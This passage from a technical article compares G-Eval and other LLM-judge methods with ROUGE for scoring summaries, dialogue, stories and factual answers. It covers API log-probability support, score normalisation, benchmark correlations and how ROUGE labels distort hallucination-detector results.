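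From GPT-5.1 on, some models do return probabilities if the developer switches reasoning off, but not reliably. G-Eval needs the probabilities of several possible scores, not just the one the model chose. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, another forum thread, one developer got five alternatives from GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned an error when asked for more than one. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. A third thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports no probabilities at all when the answer had to follow a fixed data format, a common way to make a judge's output easy to process. None of these tests covers GPT-6.

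Other companies vary in whether they provide log probabilities. According to Galileo's guide, Google's Gemini provides up to 20 alternatives. However, Jiri_Podivin reports in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that a request for them from Gemini 2.0 Flash failed when made through an interface designed for OpenAI's software. Anthropic has a similar interface for Claude and lists its log probabilities field as always empty. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported settings, so a developer may not get an error message when the probabilities are missing.

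Open models that researchers run on their own computers don't have this problem, which is one reason the studies of number preference used them. With closed models, researchers can instead sample many answers, as the original G-Eval did with GPT-4. Sampling also works for judges that reason before scoring, and it captures the variation between lines of reasoning. But 20 answers cost about 20 times as much as one, and reasoning makes each answer longer.

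Software that offers "G-Eval" handles these limits differently:

- Comet's *G-Eval* describes the version in the company's Opik library. It uses whole scores from 0 to 10, requests the 20 most likely tokens and divides the weighted average by 10. It warns that newer models may not supply probabilities and that scores can vary between judges. Its default judge is GPT-5 nano, from a series for which the forum tests report that OpenAI's interface rejects such requests.
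- DeepEval's *G-Eval* describes weighted scores from 1 to 5, with GPT-5.4 as the default judge, and returns a result from 0 to 1 with a written reason. Confident AI's *G-Eval*, from the company behind DeepEval, gives the scale as 0 to 10.
- Kiln AI offers the weighted score and a plain judge score as separate options.

DeepEval also writes new evaluation steps on every run unless the user supplies them, and its documentation lists this as the usual cause of inconsistent scores. In the original method, the steps stay the same. Two teams that report a "G-Eval score" may therefore have used different scales and different steps, and one may not have weighted the score. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists weighting as an optional part of G-Eval.

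### Three meanings of normalisation

Papers and software use "normalising" for three different operations. Their effects differ, so it helps to have separate names for them.

**Renormalising** makes the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1. Their sum may initially be less than 1 because the judge also gives some probability to other tokens, such as a word that begins a sentence. Suppose the scores 3, 4 and 5 in the paraphrase example have probabilities of 0.09, 0.54 and 0.27, which add up to 0.9. The weighted sum is then 3.78, and dividing it by 0.9 restores the score of 4.2.

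Skipping this step can change a ranking. A text with a true weighted score of 3.9 and no missing probability would rank above the paraphrase at 3.78, although the judge rated the paraphrase higher. The formula in the G-Eval paper doesn't show the division, so anyone implementing the formula has to add it.

**Rescaling** moves a score to another range, usually 0 to 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, the formula (s − 1)/4 turns 4.2 into 0.80. Some people divide by 5 instead, which gives 0.84. The two formulas differ most at the bottom of the scale, where a score of 1 becomes 0 with the first and 0.20 with the second.

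Both formulas keep the texts in the same order and leave correlations unchanged, but the choice of formula can change whether a text passes. With DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5, a text with a score of 2.6 would fail under the first formula (0.40) and pass under the second (0.52).

**Calibration** adjusts the judge's scores so that their level matches that of human ratings. It requires data from people, which the other two operations don't. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, use it to predict how satisfied a particular user will be with a chatbot's replies, since some users rate more generously than others. They tried two methods, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a judge gives four new replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the user's past ratings were 3, 3, 3 and 5:

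| Method | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|
| Shift the scores so that their mean matches the user's past mean | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Keep the order but match the distribution of past ratings | 3, 3, 3, 5 |

The shift keeps the differences between the replies' scores, except where rounding or the limits of the scale change them. The second method reproduces how often this user gives each rating, but here it turns three different scores into the same rating.

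Both methods work only if the new replies are about as good as the old ones. If a chatbot has improved a lot, matching its scores to the user's past average will hide the improvement. Having people rate a sample of the new replies avoids this problem but takes more work.

Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 does not calibrate them against human ratings, so a judge that is stricter than a human expert remains just as strict.

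### Comparing G-Eval with ROUGE-1

Rescaled G-Eval scores and ROUGE-1 scores both run from 0 to 1, but the same number means different things on each. A ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.6 means that the shared words amount to 60% of the average length of the two texts. A rescaled G-Eval score of 0.6 corresponds to 3.4 on the original 1-to-5 scale, a little above the middle for one criterion. Neither score means that the text is 60% correct, and 0.6 could be excellent on one measure and mediocre on the other.

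Averaging the two scores creates a further problem, because the measure whose scores vary more has more influence on the ranking. Here is an invented example with three summaries:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | G-Eval (rescaled) | Simple average | Average of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.61 |

The simple average ranks the summaries B, C, A, as G-Eval does. ROUGE-1 does not change the order because its scores are so close together.

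Standardising gives the two measures equal influence. It subtracts the mean of the three summaries' scores on each measure and divides by their standard deviation, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean. Summary A then moves up to second place because it has the highest ROUGE-1 score. Converting the scores to ranks has a similar effect and is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but it discards the size of the differences between scores.

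Standardised scores and ranks show only how a text compares with the others in the set, so adding a fourth summary can change the results for the first three. Converting ROUGE-1 and G-Eval scores to either form also doesn't make them measure the same quality.

Normalised scores are more useful for finding disagreements between the two measures. A text that ranks near the top on G-Eval and near the bottom on ROUGE-1 may be a good paraphrase, or it may be a fluent text that the judge overrated, so it is worth having a person read it. Giving the two measures equal weight is also only a default. If one tracks quality better, it should count for more, but only human ratings of the same kind of text can establish that.

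## Agreement with human ratings on benchmark datasets

The first comparison of G-Eval with ROUGE-1 used SummEval's expert ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues gathered the 1,600 rated summaries from 16 systems released between 2017 and 2019, each of which summarized the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Liu and colleagues tested metrics against these ratings at the item level. They correlated each metric's ranking of an article's 16 summaries with the experts' ranking, then averaged the correlations over the 100 articles. The table gives their Spearman correlations from 2023, including those for two metrics that use smaller neural networks. BERTScore compares the candidate with the reference, as ROUGE-1 does, but can match words with similar meanings. UniEval is a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality.

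| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Kendall's tau of 0.418, compared with 0.150 for ROUGE-1. Leaving ties aside, this means that G-Eval put about 71% of pairs of summaries in the same order as the experts, while ROUGE-1 did so for about 58% and guessing would for 50%.

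ROUGE-1 did best on relevance, probably because a reference shows which facts a person thought worth including. A reference is much less useful for judging whether the candidate's sentences are well written or follow from one another.

BERTScore can recognise paraphrases, yet its average is only 0.033 higher than ROUGE-1's, so strict word matching doesn't explain most of the gap between ROUGE-1 and G-Eval. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both compare the candidate with a reference, whereas G-Eval is given the article, as the experts were. Some of G-Eval's advantage may therefore come from having better information, not only from understanding language better.

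Most of the improvement also didn't require GPT-4. On average, UniEval closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between ROUGE-1 and G-Eval with GPT-4, and it beat G-Eval with GPT-3.5. UniEval and G-Eval with GPT-4 were almost level on coherence and fluency. GPT-4 made the most difference on relevance, where UniEval closed less than half the gap.

### Chatbot replies

Liu and colleagues also used Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which a chatbot should use supplied facts. People had rated the replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses those facts). ROUGE-L, used here instead of ROUGE-1, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.244 with these ratings, compared with 0.588 for G-Eval with GPT-4 and 0.585 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5.

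Word overlap is a poor way to score dialogue because a message can have many good replies. If someone asks "Have you read anything good lately?", two excellent answers may name different books and share almost no words. ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings was lowest for naturalness (0.146) and highest for groundedness (0.327). This may be because a reply that uses the supplied fact will probably share some names or terms with the reference.

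UniEval's average Pearson correlation was 0.552, close to the 0.575 of G-Eval with GPT-4, but its average Spearman correlation was 0.417, far below G-Eval's.

### Factual consistency in copied and reworded summaries

The third benchmark, QAGS, tests whether a metric can detect summaries that the article doesn't support. It has two parts. Summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail part stay close to the article's wording, while those in the XSum part reword it heavily. The table shows Spearman correlations with human judgements of consistency, again for the 2023 models.

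| Metric | Mostly copied (CNN/Daily Mail) | Mostly reworded (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.418 | 0.083 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.324 | −0.011 |
| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.516 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.685 | 0.537 |

Both ROUGE variants correlated moderately with human ratings on the copied summaries and hardly at all on the reworded ones. This is probably because a sentence copied from the article is nearly always accurate and also tends to share words with the reference, which was based on the same article, so its ROUGE score rises. When a system departs from the article's wording, it loses overlap and has more chances to make a mistake.

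That link disappears when every summary is a rewording. Accuracy can then depend on a single word, such as "raised" instead of "lowered" in the blood pressure example, and one word hardly changes the overlap.

SummEval offers some support for this explanation. Fabbri and colleagues measured the length of the passages each system copied from the articles, which requires no reference summary. At the system level, this measure correlated more strongly with the consistency ratings than ROUGE-1 did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.65 compared with 0.53.

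### Ranking systems instead of summaries

ROUGE-1 looks considerably better on SummEval when ranking systems by average quality. The table compares item-level Kendall's tau from Liu and colleagues with system-level figures from Fabbri and colleagues.

| Metric and level | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, item level | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.094 | 0.252 |
| ROUGE-1, system level | 0.250 | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.412 |
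| ROUGE-L, item level | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.237 |
| ROUGE-L, system level | 0.074 | 0.147 | 0.258 | 0.235 |

Averaging over 100 articles removes much of the noise in ROUGE-1. Its tau of 0.529 for consistency means it ordered about 76% of system pairs correctly, but for coherence it still got more than a third wrong. Some of the improvement may come from having more references, because the system-level scores used 11 per article and the item-level scores may have used fewer.

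ROUGE-L gained much less from averaging. The choice of systems may have put it at a disadvantage, because when a system had several versions, Fabbri and colleagues kept the one with the highest ROUGE-L score. That would tend to narrow the differences in ROUGE-L scores and make the systems harder to rank by that metric.

Bhandari and colleagues got a more favourable result for ROUGE by instead asking crowd workers which facts from the reference a reader could infer from the candidate. They split each reference into short facts, about ten on average. One reference, describing Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto, contained 13 facts, and the BART model's summary conveyed seven of them. The summary earned credit for saying that Thomas Müller was the competition's highest-scoring German, even though it worded this differently from the reference. It would have earned no credit for an important fact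 that the reference left out.

Measured against the crowd workers' scores, ROUGE-2 recall was the best of eight metrics at ranking 25 systems. ROUGE-1 was the most reliable at identifying the better of two sentence-copying systems. The scoring method favours recall metrics like these, though, because the crowd workers also measured how much of the reference the candidate covered. The SummEval experts rated qualities that a reference doesn't capture.

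Even with this advantage, ROUGE ranked the best systems less reliably. When Bhandari and colleagues pooled copying and rewording systems and looked only at the best few, every metric's correlation with the human scores fell, in some cases below zero. Researchers make this kind of comparison when they test whether a new system beats the current best one.

LLM judges can also be better at comparing systems than at scoring single texts. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broadly followed the human ratings when scores were averaged for each model, but it often diverged from them on individual excerpts, especially where the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. People rated only 12 responses per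 model, so the averages are rough.

### What better references change

Raters scored SummEval's references below BART's summaries on relevance (3.77 against 4.25) as well as coherence. The problem of weak references became more obvious with GPT-3. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of systems trained for the task, although GPT-3's had lower ROUGE scores. A system trained on a dataset learns to imitate its references, including their style and faults. GPT-3 worked from an instruction without such training, so its summaries scored lower on ROUGE even when readers liked them.

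Better references make the contest between people and models much closer. Liu and colleagues describe a dataset from Zhang and colleagues (2023), who hired freelance writers to produce high-quality news summaries and had annotators compare them with summaries by GPT-3.5. The annotators hardly agreed on which were better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.07. (G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even where people preferred the writers'.)

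Good references still don't solve ROUGE's problem, because competent writers summarise the same article in different words. When *References Matter* scored each human-written SummEval reference against the others for the same article, the average ROUGE-L score was only 28.5 out of 100. For a typical article, ROUGE-1 scores spanned about 35 points for the human-written summaries and less than 20 for the systems' summaries. The two ranges used different sets of references, so the comparison is approximate.

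The choice of reference can also change which system scores highest. *References Matter* repeatedly drew one reference per article at random and ranked the systems by their ROUGE scores. The rankings from different draws correlated only weakly to moderately, and some pairs correlated negatively. A narrow ROUGE win reported with one reference per article might therefore have been a loss with another, equally reasonable set of references.

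### Old systems, public ratings and noisy raters

SummEval's systems predate ChatGPT, and their errors are not typical of current models. More than half of the systems averaged at least 4.9 out of 5 for consistency, while the two worst averaged 3.3 and 3.4. A metric could therefore agree fairly well with the human consistency ratings just by giving low scores to the output of a few bad systems.

Summaries by current models differ less in quality than those by older models. *References Matter* collected new ratings of summaries that four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote for 48 documents in 12 genres. The models' average coherence ratings all fell between 4.42 and 4.75. Reference-based metrics had little or no correlation with the ratings, partly because the summaries were so similar in quality that any metric would have difficulty ranking them.

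GPT-4 may also have seen some of SummEval's ratings in training, since they were public before OpenAI released the model. The best evidence against this as the main explanation for the agreement with human ratings comes from ratings that didn't exist when the judge was trained. Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings for summaries of Amazon product reviews in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*. They took 32 products with eight reviews each, and three raters scored 13 summaries per product on seven criteria. Nine of the 13 summaries came from LLMs, three from older systems and one from a person.

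G-Eval with GPT-3.5 had Spearman correlations with human ratings between 0.59 and 0.79 on the seven criteria, higher than on SummEval. ROUGE-1's correlations were all negative, from −0.30 to −0.44, so summaries that shared more words with the reference tended to get worse ratings.

The references explain at least part of this, because they were written in the first person, as if they were reviews. Older systems trained on reviews may well have imitated that style, and raters gave them average scores of only 1.5 to 2.3 for covering the main points, compared with 3.7 to 4.9 for the LLMs. The result is strong evidence against using ROUGE-1 with references like these, but it doesn't show that ROUGE-1 would correlate negatively with human ratings if the references were well chosen. The mix of very weak and very strong systems also made the judge's task easier than choosing between good summaries.

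Rater noise in SummEval is unlikely to account for most of the gap between G-Eval's 0.51 and a perfect score. If the experts' final agreement of 0.71 is the reliability of one rater, the highest possible Pearson correlation with the average of three raters is about 0.94 by Cumlin's formula. Using the first-round agreement of 0.41 instead gives a limit of 0.82. The true limit is probably lower for summaries of a single article, since they vary less in quality.

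### Newer judges on SummEval

Later judges have not consistently matched GPT-4's 2023 results. The table shows Spearman correlations from two studies that applied G-Eval's prompting method to SummEval, with the original figures for comparison.

| Judge | Study | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Liu and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Herserant and Guigue | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
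| Qwen 2.5 72B | Herserant and Guigue | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | Sadeghi and colleagues | 0.20 | not tested | not tested | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Sadeghi and colleagues | 0.29 | not tested | not tested | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Sadeghi and colleagues | 0.36 | not tested | not tested | 0.20 |

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, ran two open models on their own hardware. Gemma beat the original GPT-4 result on consistency and came close on coherence and relevance, but neither model's fluency scores correlated usefully with the experts'. Fluency ratings are hard to predict because most summaries scored near 5, but this doesn't fully explain the weak results, since UniEval reached a correlation of 0.34 in the same study. Qwen did worse than Gemma on all four criteria despite being more than twice the size.

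The low fluency result brought Gemma's average down to 0.42, about the same as UniEval's 0.43. ROUGE-1 averaged 0.18, close to its earlier figure. ROUGE scored the dataset in 11 seconds and UniEval in about five minutes, while G-Eval took almost four and a half hours to score the four criteria with Gemma and nearly 18 hours with Qwen.

Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, tested three of OpenAI's smaller models on coherence and relevance. All three correlated with human ratings much less than GPT-4 did in the 2023 results. GPT-4o mini was only slightly better than ROUGE-1 on coherence, and GPT-4.1 nano was worse than ROUGE-1 on relevance. Adding hints about which features of a text matter to human raters improved most of the correlations, but by at most 0.06.

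A small model can apparently do better with a different set-up. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, report an average of 0.520 for Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used their own prompt and seem to have calculated one correlation over all 1,600 summaries. That method also rewards a judge for correctly scoring some articles' summaries higher than others', so 0.520 isn't directly comparable with G-Eval's 0.514.

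None of these judges is among the leading models of 2026, so the results don't show how well G-Eval could work with the best model now available. They do show that the 2023 correlations depend on using GPT-4 as the judge, so a team that runs the same prompts on a cheaper model may get a much less accurate metric.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five current models, using both human raters and LLM judges. Agreement between the raters and the judges depended on the criterion. For informativeness and faithfulness, both found a statistically significant difference between the human-written summaries and those of every model. For coherence, they agreed on whether the difference was significant for only one of the five models.

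### Creative writing

Stories are a harder test because surprise and originality can't be checked against a source document. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories by five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated them on the same criteria, with a separate prompt for each.

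On the human-written stories, the judge's Kendall's tau with the human ratings was 0.01 for surprise and 0.23 for overall creativity. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration (how detailed and developed a story is). The correlation was not statistically significant for four of the 11 criteria, including novelty and surprise.

The judge hardly used the lower part of the scale. It gave the human-written stories an average of 4.77 for surprise, while people gave them 3.20. It also gave every LLM-written story the maximum score of 5 on six criteria, including originality and creativity, so no correlation can be calculated for those criteria. G-Eval's weighted scores might have broken some of these ties. But ties alone wouldn't produce a tau of 0.01 for surprise, because a judge that ordered the remaining pairs correctly would still have a clearly positive tau.

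The human ratings were noisy too, with an average of only 2.2 ratings per story. This probably lowered all the correlations, but it is unlikely to explain a value so close to zero. Even if the noise in a single rating had three times the variance of the true differences between stories, the maximum Pearson correlation under Cumlin's formula would be about 0.65. A larger limitation is that the study tested only one judge, a 2024 model, and did not use the G-Eval method. The result is a reason for caution about using LLM judges for fiction, but it does not show how well the best current judge would perform.

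Tutone and colleagues tested seven measures calculated by formula, but not ROUGE, which would make little sense for stories because a story that closely matched a reference would hardly be original. One of the seven, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a story's phrasing already appears on the web. Its correlation with human ratings of creativity was 0.07, and most correlations for the other measures were between −0.2 and 0.2.

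The judge and the volunteers also seem to have rated different qualities as "creativity", although both had the same definition. The volunteers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with their ratings for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and did not correlate with its scores for surprise.

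## Factual answers on which ROUGE and an LLM judge conflict

Factual questions are easier to test with than summaries or stories, because people can check whether an answer is right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used such questions to examine whether ROUGE or an LLM judge is right when the two disagree. The judge was right in most of the disagreements that people settled.

Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three public datasets, one of which, NQ-Open, consists of real Google searches. The prompt told them to be as brief as possible. Each answer then got two labels:

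- **ROUGE:** the answer counted as false if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference was below 0.3.
- **Judge:** GPT-4o mini read the question, the reference and the answer, and chose "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Refusals counted as false.

Unlike G-Eval, this judge picks a category and doesn't weight scores by probability. Both ROUGE and the judge also used the same reference answer, whereas G-Eval's input on SummEval included the article.

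### How people settled the conflicts

The researchers took 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, deliberately including many on which the ROUGE and LLM judge labels conflicted. Three people labelled each answer, with an agreement of 0.799 (Cohen's kappa). The table compares both methods with the human consensus. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were false, and recall is the share of false answers that the method flagged.

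| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Only one set of whole-number counts fits these figures, and in it the "agreement" column is Cohen's kappa. People marked 70 of the 200 answers as false, and each method rejected 67 of those 70. The LLM judge also rejected 24 of the 130 correct answers, while ROUGE rejected 100.

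In this sample, ROUGE therefore erred by rejecting correct answers, not by accepting false ones. The paper's abstract matches the table in reporting high recall and very low precision, but a later passage contradicts both by stating that ROUGE has high precision and misses many false answers.

The sample contained far more conflicts than a random one would, so the 0.142 does not measure ROUGE's agreement with people on ordinary answers. Not every item was a conflict. Based on the counts, at most 130 were, and the judge was right on at least 79% of those conflicts.

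Conflicts were also common outside the sample. When Mistral answered NQ-Open without seeing any example answers, it got 7.8% of the questions right according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. The ROUGE and judge labels therefore differed on at least 31% of the answers.

### Three kinds of conflict

*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example of each way ROUGE went wrong. The F1 scores in this table follow from the formula.

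| Conflict | Question | Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in other words | What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0.00 |
| Wrong answer with shared words | How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 |
| Long answer to a short reference | When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 |

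With a ROUGE cut-off of 0.3, only the wrong answer passes. ROUGE-1 gives the same three scores, because word order can't matter when at most one word matches. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that most references in the question-answering datasets it examined were similarly short, with only one or two words, which makes the ROUGE variants largely interchangeable there.

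Long answers caused the most errors. If an answer of n words contains all r words of the reference in order, its F1 is 2r/(n + r). This reaches the 0.3 cut-off only if the answer is at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference. When the reference is a single word, any answer of six or more words fails, even if it is correct. In the experiment, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the cut-off.

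ROUGE-L recall doesn't have this problem and gives the Jane Austen answer a perfect score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared several scoring methods with human labels for 450 answers, each checked by four people. LLM judges agreed most closely with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires the answer to contain the whole reference.

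ROUGE-L F1 favoured short answers, and how well it matched human judgements depended heavily on the cut-off. The best cut-off also differed between datasets, so a team can't just copy one that worked elsewhere. Recall is less sensitive to the cut-off but easier to exploit. For example, the answer "22, 23 or 24 episodes" gets full recall on the *Grey's Anatomy* question without committing to one number.

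### Why detectors of false answers look better with ROUGE labels

Labeling errors also distort research on hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. A hallucination detector tries to flag them without knowing the correct answer. One simple detector is perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were false, and many have used ROUGE to decide.

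The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. Only the labels changed. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it calculates that percentage from the lower number. Relative to the ROUGE figure, the drop is 31%. Even that understates the change, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, or by about three-quarters.

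The next table gives averages over the three datasets. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Eigenscore and eRank analyse the model's internal activations as it writes. The last row uses only the length of the answer.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
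| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length beat every other detector for both models under ROUGE's labels, as one would expect if ROUGE marks long answers as false regardless of their content. Under the judge's labels, length was still somewhat useful because false answers did tend to be longer, but semantic entropy was clearly better.

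For Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. Eigenscore and eRank lost the most for Llama. Their scores were also strongly correlated with answer length (0.83 and 0.76), so they had probably gained from ROUGE's length bias.

Santilli and colleagues explain why such a shared bias is worse than random noise. Random label errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. With equal numbers of correct and false answers, flipping a random 10% of the labels lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74 and one of 0.70 to 0.66, so the better detector stays ahead. But if the labels and a detector both depend on length, the errors favour that detector.

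A researcher could choose the labels that make a favoured detector look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with perplexity, which ranked among the top three detectors in 44.4% of cases when they picked the scoring method that suited it best, compared with 12.5% when they averaged over several LLM judges.

LLM judges also mislabel answers. GPT-4o mini rejected 18% of the correct answers in the human check, and Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the choice of a single judge could add a standard deviation of up to 0.04 to a detector's AUROC. Using four judges roughly halved that deviation. A lead of a few hundredths in AUROC under one judge, such as Eigenscore's over answer length for Mistral, is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

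AUROC also assesses ROUGE more fairly on ordinary answers, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. ROUGE's AUROC against the judge's labels was 0.878 for Llama's answers and 0.825 for Mistral's, higher than those of BERTScore and the three other metrics compared. ROUGE scores thus contained a good deal of information about which answers were correct, and using a fixed cut-off of 0.3 discarded much of it.

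### Repeating an answer

To separate length from content, *The Illusion of Progress* repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers and tested detection again with ROUGE's labels. Repetition adds no facts, so a sound test of detection should not improve because of it. But AUROC rose on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
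| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The paper presents this as evidence that repetition can manipulate ROUGE scores. Repetition lowers an answer's own ROUGE F1, though readers might take the paper's claim to mean the opposite. The table reports the success of detection, not the scores of the answers. An answer identical to the reference scores 1, two copies of it score 0.67, five score 0.33, and six score below the cut-off. Repetition thus causes correct answers to be labelled "hallucinations", which makes the labels depend even more on length.

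### Why example answers narrow the gap

The two methods agreed more when the prompt included five sample questions with very short answers, such as "Paris" and "Cheetah". Mistral had often given long answers despite the instruction to be brief, and the examples showed the expected format. The table gives the percentage of Mistral's answers that each method labelled correct.

| Dataset | ROUGE, no examples | ROUGE, five examples | Judge, no examples | Judge, five examples |
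|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 7.8 | 20.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD | 5.8 | 16.0 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 29.0 | 53.8 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

With the examples, Mistral's accuracy as measured by the LLM judge fell slightly on two datasets and rose by five percentage points on the third, whereas ROUGE alone would suggest large gains on all three. Most of the apparent improvement came from answers that looked more like the references.

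The other kinds of conflict remain even when answers are short. With examples in the prompt, ROUGE rated 22.0% of Llama's SQuAD answers correct and the judge only 18.3%, so ROUGE must have accepted some answers that the judge rejected. For Mistral, perplexity still looked much better with ROUGE's labels than with the judge's, averaging 0.777 compared with 0.635.

### Judges that don't see the reference

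An LLM judge has a harder task if it must work out the correct answer from a source text. In the contest described in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025), language models answered questions about textbooks, lectures and fact-checking articles. Three judges, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored the answers from 0 to 100 using the source texts but no reference answers.

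Šindelář and Bojar compared these scores with ROUGE-L recall, which did use a reference. They divided both scales into three equal bands and checked how often a judge's score fell in the same band as the ROUGE score. For the three judges, the bands matched on only 27%, 36% and 33% of answers, about as often as random guessing would. Agreement was lowest in the middle band, where the ROUGE score indicates a roughly half-correct answer, and no judge exceeded 7% there.

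That result is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the bands are based on ROUGE scores rather than human judgments. "23 episodes" falls in the middle band because its recall is 0.5, but the answer is wrong, so a good judge should score it lower. Šindelář and Bojar also noticed that models asked for a score from 0 to 100 often gave only 0 or 100, which leaves the middle band nearly empty.

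Some references were also poor, since language models had written many of them. On questions from human experts, agreement rose to 46% for Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano but fell slightly for Mistral.

A separate test shows that the judges made serious mistakes. Šindelář and Bojar shuffled the words of some answers and paired others with the wrong source text, so the scores should have dropped to nearly 0. GPT-4.1 nano's average fell from 66 to 13, Gemma's from 83 to 33, and Mistral's only from 62 to 55. These are small models, and stronger judges might do much better.

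There was less conflict over which system gave the best answers. ROUGE-L recall, the judges' average scores and a brief manual check all put the same system first out of three. (The paper's discussion says that the judges preferred another system, but its own table of their scores does not support this.)

### Testing whether a model has forgotten a fact

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular information, such as private data, from a trained model without damaging the rest. A common test is to ask the model about the targeted facts and compare its answers with reference answers. A low ROUGE score counts as success, so when a correct answer scores low, the unlearning appears to have worked even though the model can still produce the fact.

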